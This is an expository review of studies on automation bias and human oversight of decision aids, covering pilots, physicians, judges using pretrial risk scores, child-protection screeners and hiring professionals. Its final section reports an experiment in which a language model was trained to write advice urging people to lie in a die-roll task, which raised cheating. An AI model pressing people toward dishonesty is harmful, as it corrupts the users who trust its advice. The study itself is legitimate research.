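### The flight-simulator experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, made this comparison using a simulated flying task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight short flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button.

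Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, the aid gave the right instruction 88 times, no instruction 6 times and a wrong instruction 6 times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every failure by checking them.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
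|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other two figures in that column from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

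The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, and their average guess was 81%, so excessive trust in the aid does not explain these errors. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. The students also followed the moving target no better than the other group, so the attention they saved did not improve their tracking.

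In the 1999 experiment that made automation bias famous, students with the aid got five more of the 100 events right than students without it, so the aid was worth having even though it was imperfect. They did worse on the 12 events where the aid failed. The paper's summary says that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of those 12 events but not of all 100. Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the disparity "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

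### How often the advice must be right

These figures give an estimate of the break-even point, the share of right advice above which an aid helps overall. Right instructions raised the students' accuracy from about 82% to 94%, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. When the aid was silent or wrong, accuracy fell from about 99% to 47%, a loss of 51.6 points. Each failure therefore lowered accuracy about four times as much as a right instruction raised it, which puts the break-even point at about 80% (51.6 / (51.6 + 12.7)). The aid was above that point, since it was right 88% of the time.

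The 80% break-even point may be too high, because students without the aid did surprisingly well on the 12 events where it failed. The scoring is probably part of the reason. When the aid was silent, pressing any button counted as noticing the event. Some of the wrong instructions may also have been false alarms, which a student without the aid would get right by doing nothing. If the unaided students had done only as well on these 12 events as on the other 88, the break-even point would be 73%.

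However, the calculation gives every event equal weight. If the aid failed on events that mattered twice as much as the others, it would have to be right 89% of the time to avoid doing net harm, and this aid would have done slightly more harm than good. A hospital or an air force would therefore need to know which cases its software gets wrong as well as how many.

The break-even point also depends on how closely operators watch the machine, which can change as the machine improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore be less likely to notice when a better aid fails, even though it fails less often.

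### Deliberately wrong advice in medicine

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. The rest received unaltered recommendations.

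Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three altered ones, scores on those three were about 28 points lower. Using the model was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians used it.

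The trial shows that physicians do worse with bad advice than with good advice. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given bad advice did worse than they would have alone. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a good deal without removing the problem.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. This comparison also lacks ratings made without suggestions.

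*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals with an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

In 2026 several studies used the natural errors of real AI systems instead of planted ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then answered again after seeing an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

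Physicians who were wrong switched to the system's answer 64% of the time when it was right, while those who were right gave up the correct answer 35% of the time when the system was wrong. These physicians could tell good advice from bad to a useful degree, unlike the Nigerian health workers who followed helpful and unhelpful suggestions about equally often.

The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The key threshold was 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38.

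In the study, the rate of automation bias was about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the experts must have given in to more than 7% of the wrong advice they disagreed with. They did not give in more often under time pressure, but when they did give in under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. The researchers had too few cases to test these differences statistically.

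*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI for reading lung tissue. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and diagnoses improved more often than they worsened. Accepting every wrong prediction could have lowered the pathologists' accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. Automation bias is most harmful when advice is good enough for people to rely on but still wrong fairly often.

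### Experience with AI and skill at the task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

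Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to judge it about right. They measured background with questions about knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance that a participant would switch answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

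This pattern fits the theory, but switching is a poor measure of over-reliance because it counts good and bad switches alike. The people with the most background in AI may have rejected more wrong advice, more right advice, or both. The paper's appendix has some better evidence, on participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. Their accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

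The estimate for people who knew the most about AI is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Skill at the task also affected how often people switched. Participants who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the original sample aged 25 or under. They looked at the easier trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%. The cadets were no more willing to take correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials.

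Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but the two groups differed in other ways. The civilians took the test in 2022 and came from nine countries, while the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians were doing little better than chance, which gave them good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI, but they could not adjust for every difference between cadets and civilians.

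The medical experiments also suggest that skill at the task helps operators resist wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, more than twice the rate of inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that more advanced radiology residents were much less prone to automation bias than junior ones, though it tested only 20 residents. Operators who can work out the answer themselves have something to compare the advice with. But wrong suggestions still affected even the very experienced radiologists badly, since their accuracy was 82% with correct suggestions and 46% with wrong ones.

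### Explanations, training and accountability

The right remedy for automation bias depends on why people follow wrong advice. People may never look at the contrary evidence, or they may see it and trust the machine more. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine that a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine was failing. When the students knew how reliable each source was, they generally believed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that students in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges.

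If so, making people check should help, but Skitka found this hard to do. In a second simulator experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Telling them they must verify every instruction had no clear effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or adding a second crew member. Teaching them about commission and omission errors helped somewhat. Students who received this training followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after the usual training.

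The same teaching did not reduce omission errors. Operators who have learned to be wary of instructions can check each one when it appears, but nothing prompts them to check when an instruction is missing. To avoid omission errors, they have to keep monitoring everything themselves, even though the aid was meant to relieve them of that work.

Training users has had limited success with language models too. In a small pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked with a chatbot. They still did not reliably recognise when the chatbot had helped or misled them.

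Another common proposal is for the machine to explain its advice so that the operator can spot errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

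In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians first saw a language model's answer and later its written reasoning as well. When the answer was biased, the reasoning did not help them recover. The estimates are so imprecise that they give almost no indication of the size of the effect.

An explanation helps only if checking it is easier than working out the answer. A radiologist may see at once that a highlighted area is normal tissue. A paragraph of fluent reasoning is harder to check, and it may make a wrong answer more convincing.

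Chanda and colleagues' results on citations illustrate both possibilities. When the AI was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When the AI was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a cited source supported the AI's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they did not.

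The citations may not have caused all of this difference. The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support in the source. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations. It does show that physicians can still be wrong when a source seems to support the AI's answer, so checking the citation doesn't guarantee that they will catch an error.

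Evidence is mixed on whether holding operators accountable for their decisions helps. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and made some accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so an employer may not get the same result by announcing that it will hold people responsible.

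Making it easier to correct the machine may be more practical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. People were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort, and those with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer errors. Requiring a written reason for every override could therefore discourage operators from correcting the machine's errors.

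### When the software is switched off

Operators who get used to an aid may do worse when they have to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A standard measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

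Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

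HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the drop appeared at several centres and among most of the doctors.

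The study was observational and had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so anything else that changed between the autumn of 2021 and the following winter could have contributed to the drop. Patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, such as why they came for the examination.

The workload changed too. The researchers counted 795 examinations before AI was introduced. Over about the same length of time afterwards, there were 648 without AI and, according to The ASCO Post, 734 with it, for a total of 1,382. If these figures cover all the work the doctors did, they were performing 74% more examinations and may have been more hurried or tired.

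The results with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they performed with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they achieved before it was introduced, even though earlier randomised trials had found that AI raises detection. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen so far that the software could not make up for it, or something else had lowered detection both with and without AI. In the second case, AI caused less of the drop than the headline figure suggests, and perhaps none of it.

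Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen and searched less actively without it. That would be an omission error that persists after the software is removed, and it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

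A lasting effect of either kind would complicate trials that compare people with and without an aid. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, told The ASCO Post that doctors in earlier colonoscopy trials may already have been worse at unaided examinations because they also used AI. If so, those trials overstated the benefit of AI. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning some doctors to work entirely without AI for several months while others keep using it, then testing both groups with the software off.

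## Risk scores for judges, child-protection workers and other officials

A doctor who overrides an alert may be breaking a guideline, but the law usually expects a judge or social worker to depart from a risk score in some cases. Officials can use that freedom to correct a score that leaves out important evidence, but also to treat two people with the same score differently.

### From a score to a legal decision

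After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused may go home before trial. The judge can accept a promise to return to court, set money bail (a sum the accused must post to leave jail) or, in some places, order detention. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a consensus that people who have not been convicted should stay out of jail unless the risks of release are high enough. States differ on which risks judges should consider. New York law directs judges to consider the risk that the defendant will miss court, while Arizona law also includes the risk of a new crime.

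This presumption of release is a standard that takes judgement to apply, and a risk score turns part of that judgement into a routine step. A court employee adds up points for facts such as earlier missed court dates and converts the total into a label, such as "moderate risk". A legislature or court has already attached a recommendation to each label. The judge hears the recommendation and may depart from it.

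The risk score is a prediction, but where to set the cut-off between release and bail is a policy choice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that 90% of Kentucky cases scored below the state's cut-off of 14 points, so the state recommended release without money bail in those cases. Before the reform, judges had granted it in only 32% of cases. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched that rate.

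### Kentucky's presumption of release

From June 2011, Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. A court officer telephoned the judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, and the judge decided in a few minutes. To depart from the recommendation, the judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

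Albright finds that the law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Judges therefore followed the presumption about 50% more often, but they still departed from it in more than half of the cases it covered.

The Intercept (2020) reports that a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that release without money bail in Kentucky rose 13 points in the first months, but that more than half of the rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways". Kentucky kept the same scoring method only until June 2013, so the change of method may also have contributed to the decline. But the Philadelphia hard stop also became less effective over time.

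Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance with the law would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but that it rose by only 4. This rise is smaller than Albright's 15 points, probably partly because some defendants with money bail pay it and go home anyway. When judges release these defendants without money bail, they follow the rule more closely but don't change who is in jail.

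Scores may have had more effect elsewhere. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared defendants booked just before and just after the adoption of a score in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*. After adoption, judges released more people without money bail and fewer people stayed in jail, mainly because of changes for poor defendants. Violent reoffending did not increase, but non-violent reoffending may have risen slightly. Judges followed the presumption of release more closely, but the study captures their early response, and in Kentucky the response was strongest early on.

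### Why a recommendation changes decisions

Kentucky judges could already ask for a defendant's risk level before the 2011 law, which let Albright separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. She compared cases on either side of the 14-point cut-off. Before the law, judges granted release without money bail 6.5 percentage points more often just below the cut-off than just above it. Afterwards, the difference was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is large, given that judges granted such release in only 16% of cases just above the cut-off.

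Some of that change could have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. She also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges learned almost nothing new about them from the label "low risk", yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

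Her explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can say they followed the state's advice. The public sees a mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can ever show that a person the judge jailed would have stayed out of trouble.

The results fit this account, but judges may instead have released more people because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, which would explain the results equally well. Albright's test shows that something other than information about risk changed their decisions, but her evidence that it was fear of blame is mostly anecdotal. Neither account easily explains why judges drifted back toward their earlier practices, since the law was still in place and still protected them from blame.

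A score can also expose a judge to criticism. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), on how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores, points out that relying on a score that misrepresents someone's risk can undermine an official's legitimacy. Judges who worry about this have a reason to avoid the tool even when it would protect them.

### Unequal overrides

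Kentucky's recommendation was the same for everyone with the same risk level, but judges did not follow it equally. The Intercept reports a 2019 finding that, among moderate-risk defendants, judges overrode the recommendation and set cash bail more often when the defendant was Black. In slides on her Kentucky research, Albright also reports that judges departed from the recommendation more often for Black than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

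A reform like this can improve adherence to one rule and worsen adherence to another. Suppose judges release 30% of both Black and white moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After the reform, they release 50% of the white defendants and 42% of the Black defendants. Adherence to the presumption of release has risen for both groups, but there is now an 8-point racial gap that the overall adherence rate would not show.

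Cases with equal scores may still differ, because judges also hear about the alleged incident, and those accounts could differ between groups in legally relevant ways. But when a judge needs only to say "flight risk" to explain a departure from the score, there is almost nothing for anyone to check, so a court would struggle to tell whether the departure was justified or biased.

Frequent departures from recommendations can become a legal problem. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* describes a federal case about Harris County, Texas, where judges had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. The federal courts held that the county's cash-bail system violated the constitutional right to due process because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice.

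Kentucky also took the decision away from judges in some cases, through a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme cut the hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by an estimated 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Because release is automatic, judges can't override it unequally among the people it covers. But the rule also releases the few whom a judge might have had good reason to hold, which is easier to accept for minor offences than for serious ones.

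### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score with a real judge. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants' risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses age and about eight facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or for a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the results only when the case number was even.

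Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge granted a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the score (74.8%) and 705 of 948 with it (74.4%). If adherence to the presumption of release is measured by how many people are released without bail, adherence did not change. Nobody measured whether each decision conformed to Wisconsin law, which requires judges to weigh several factors but does not fix their weights.

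But the judge did take some account of the score. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation, and in 24.5% when the judge had.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision matched it, score withheld | Judge's decision matched it, score shown |
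|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |

The judge became a little more lenient with people the tool rated as safe and somewhat stricter with people it rated as risky. The two shifts cancelled out overall.

It is hard to tell whether the new decisions were better, because nobody can observe whether a person who had to post bail would have committed a crime without it. Randomisation partly solves this problem, because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature. If fewer of the people released on a signature offend in one group, the judge must have set bail for more of the would-be offenders in that group.

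In the preliminary data, 211 people received a signature bond and went on to new criminal activity when the judge had no score, compared with 202 when the judge had one. The numbers who received a signature bond and had no new criminal activity were 494 and 503. Both differences slightly favour the score, but they could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy for any of the three risks.

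The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the recommendations had been binding. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, so the tool alone would have required bail from more people who posed no problem. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

Whether harsher decisions are worse depends on how much a needless bail order matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge alone was preferable to the tool if a needless bail order counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed court date that bail might have prevented. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The law sets no such threshold, but a presumption of release implies that needless bail is a serious error.

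In the trial, the score had no clear effect on racial differences in treatment, but there was some sign that it widened the gap between men and women. By Imai and colleagues' counts, women received a signature bond 79% of the time without the score and 84% with it, while the rate for men fell from 74% to 72%. The gap grew from about 5 to 12 points even though the tool does not use sex as an input, but the change could be due to chance.

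These results come from one judge and about 40% of the cases in the trial. They show that a judge can respond to a score without making more accurate decisions, but they are weak evidence of how other judges would respond.

### Whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied many bail judges. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, they could compare judges who release different shares of similar defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

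The better judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the others overreacted to striking events. As an example of overreaction, Albright cites the study's finding that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The study measured how well judges predicted misconduct, not whether they kept to the presumption of release.

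These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool. The Dane County judge may have been one of the better judges. The two studies also made different comparisons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked who would have offended if the algorithm had chosen which defendants to release but had released as many as the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with its own cut-off for recommending bail, which was stricter than the judge's. An algorithm can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them.

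Sentencing in Virginia raises a different difficulty because judges there had a principled reason to depart from the risk score. Stevenson and Doleac's brief covers Virginia as its second case study, and their later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examines felony sentences there in detail. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, so the scores influenced their decisions. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time, as in Kentucky.

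Judges were often lenient with young defendants even though young people reoffend more. The algorithm treats youth as a risk factor, whereas courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people are less to blame. A judge who overrides a high score for a 19-year-old may therefore be following the law's idea of a fair punishment. The study measured how closely sentences followed the scores and whether people reoffended. It gives no overall rate of compliance with sentencing principles, so it does not show whether compliance rose or fell.

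### Child-protection workers

The strongest evidence that officials can improve on a score comes from child protection. Teachers, police officers and others in the United States report suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline, and social workers decide within minutes which families to investigate. Missing a case can leave a child in danger, while an unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic.

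*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county with 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For a random half of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the chance of the child entering foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's past contact with child protection and excluded the new allegation.

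State law prevented the workers from relying on the score alone. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history and a low score. They were not supposed to investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The trial measured whether children came to harm, which the rules exist to prevent, but not how often workers followed these rules.

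Children in the group with the score scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on a combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the score had no effect. Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but this result on its own is less certain (p = 0.068). Workers did not investigate more families overall.

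The workers did not investigate more children with high scores either. But they chose different children to investigate when they had the score, a change that the tool's acceptance rate would not have shown. The children they decided not to investigate had fewer hospital visits related to harm afterwards than similar children in the control group. Among the children who were investigated, injuries were found in about 11% of cases with the score and 6% without it.

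Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed. In discussion notes, teams with the score more often used words about time, such as "new" and "prior", and more often mentioned siblings and custody. The gains were almost all in complicated cases, such as those whose notes mentioned uncertainty. A high score did not always mean that another visit would help. About 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year.

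This explanation is plausible, but the differences in the notes are small, about 4 percentage points each, and do not show which conversations led to better decisions. Seeing any score could also have reminded workers to think about family history. Either way, Grimon and Mills estimate that forcing workers to investigate every family above a fixed score would have produced worse results than letting them decide.

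The effect on equal treatment was promising but uncertain. Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but with it the rates were about the same. The trial included only 170 Black children, though, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children also seemed to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result on this point, which came from an error in how the statistical software handled the test.

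In Colorado, the score appears to have corrected the workers' unequal treatment of families, while Kentucky's judges introduced inequality by overriding equal recommendations. Working conditions may partly explain the difference. The Colorado workers discussed each family as a group, had to agree on a decision, and had trained on examples in which following the score would be wrong. Kentucky's judges decided alone, over the telephone, and could dismiss the recommendation in two words.

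Workers can also notice when a score is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a similar tool to display incorrect scores for some families. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could still compare the score with the records and the caller's account. Grimon and Mills cite this study among others showing that experts can partly correct an algorithm's faults.

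That is evidence against simple automation bias, but the study did not measure child safety. It compared the displayed scores with the correct ones, and even a correct score can be a poor guide to what a particular child needs. It is unknown whether the screeners' overrides led to closer adherence to child-protection law.

### Oversight of hiring and lending

Discrimination is harder to notice than a wrong score. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether professionals would correct it. About 1,400 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair.

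The professionals followed both systems equally often. Their oversight did not prevent the first one from discriminating, so it did not improve adherence to the rule of equal treatment. Gender bias also affected the choices people made without AI. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Better guidance might help, but the overseers also lacked information that the Pennsylvania screeners had. A screener who sees a low score next to a long record of abuse reports has evidence of an error in that case. A recruiter who sees the system rank one qualified applicant above another usually has no such evidence, because either choice could be reasonable. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations and finds that they differ for similar men and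 women, so an employer or bank can't rely on staff to catch it by reviewing one case at a time.

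## AI advice, delegation and honesty

The recruiters in the hiring experiment could not see that the system was discriminating, and doctors who followed wrong advice presumably did so in good faith. Honesty is an easier rule to follow, because someone who rolls a three on a die and reports a six knows they are lying, and telling the truth takes no skill or extra time. If software makes that person more likely to lie, the cause can't be forgetfulness or a factual mistake.

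Software could do this as an adviser that recommends what to report or as a delegate that makes the report on the person's instructions. Only the adviser is decision support in the strict sense.

### The die-roll task

Most of these experiments use a task that the economists Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced. Participants roll a die in private, report the number and earn more money for a higher one. The researchers never see the roll, so they can't tell whether any particular person lied, but they know that honest reports would average close to 3.5 and that about one in six would be a six. If 200 honest people took part, chance alone would rarely push their average above 3.75, so a group of that size that averages 4 almost certainly includes people who lied.

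Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, report that usually 40% to 70% of participants in earlier experiments were fully honest. Leib, Köbis and colleagues note in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) that people who lie in the task are also more likely to travel without a ticket and to miss work without a reason.

### Advice to cheat and advice to be honest

Leib and colleagues ran the task with 1,817 people, most of whom read a short piece of advice before reporting. Each point on the die was worth 50 pence, and one participant in ten received the money. To obtain the advice, the researchers first asked other people to write it, offering some a bonus if a reader reported honestly and others a bonus if a reader reported a six. They then trained GPT-J, a small open language model, on each set of texts and had it write its own. These are the results for participants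 who did not know whether a person or an AI had written their advice:

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Be honest, written by AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Be honest, written by a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Cheat, written by AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Cheat, written by a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

People cheated a little without advice and much more after an AI advised them to. Assuming everyone who rolled a six reported it, about 5% of those who rolled something else falsely claimed a six without advice, compared with about 19% after the AI's advice.

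Participants who knew that an AI had written the advice to cheat reported an average of 4.61, almost the same as those who did not know. Those who did not know guessed the source correctly half the time, no better than chance. A law requiring chatbots to identify themselves may be useful for other reasons, but it would not have prevented this cheating.

The AI's advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Software prompts help clinicians who have overlooked a step, but participants in this experiment already knew the rule against lying. However, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. Without advice, the average report was only 0.48 above the honest level, and the confidence interval includes reductions of up to 0.28, which is more than half of the cheating.

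In the study by Leib and colleagues, participants who had read advice to cheat rated inflating a report as more justifiable than did those who had read advice to be honest (41 against 28 on a 100-point scale), and they thought more people did it. Participants took most of the responsibility themselves. On a scale from 0 (all mine) to 100 (all the adviser's), the average was 28 for an AI adviser and 27 for a human one, and people who gave the adviser more responsibility did not report higher numbers. The advice seems to have worked as an excuse or as a sign of what others do. But participants answered these questions after reporting, so some may have called cheating justifiable because they had just cheated.

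The researchers trained GPT-J to encourage cheating, but an ordinary chatbot would probably not volunteer such advice. In *On Humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) gave language models and people the dilemma of a finance chief whose company has long issued biased reports. Investors already correct for the bias, so switching to truthful reports could mislead them for a while. The models favoured truthful reporting more than the people did. People followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation but tended to discount it otherwise. Honest advice may have more influence here than in the die-roll task because what honesty requires is less obvious.

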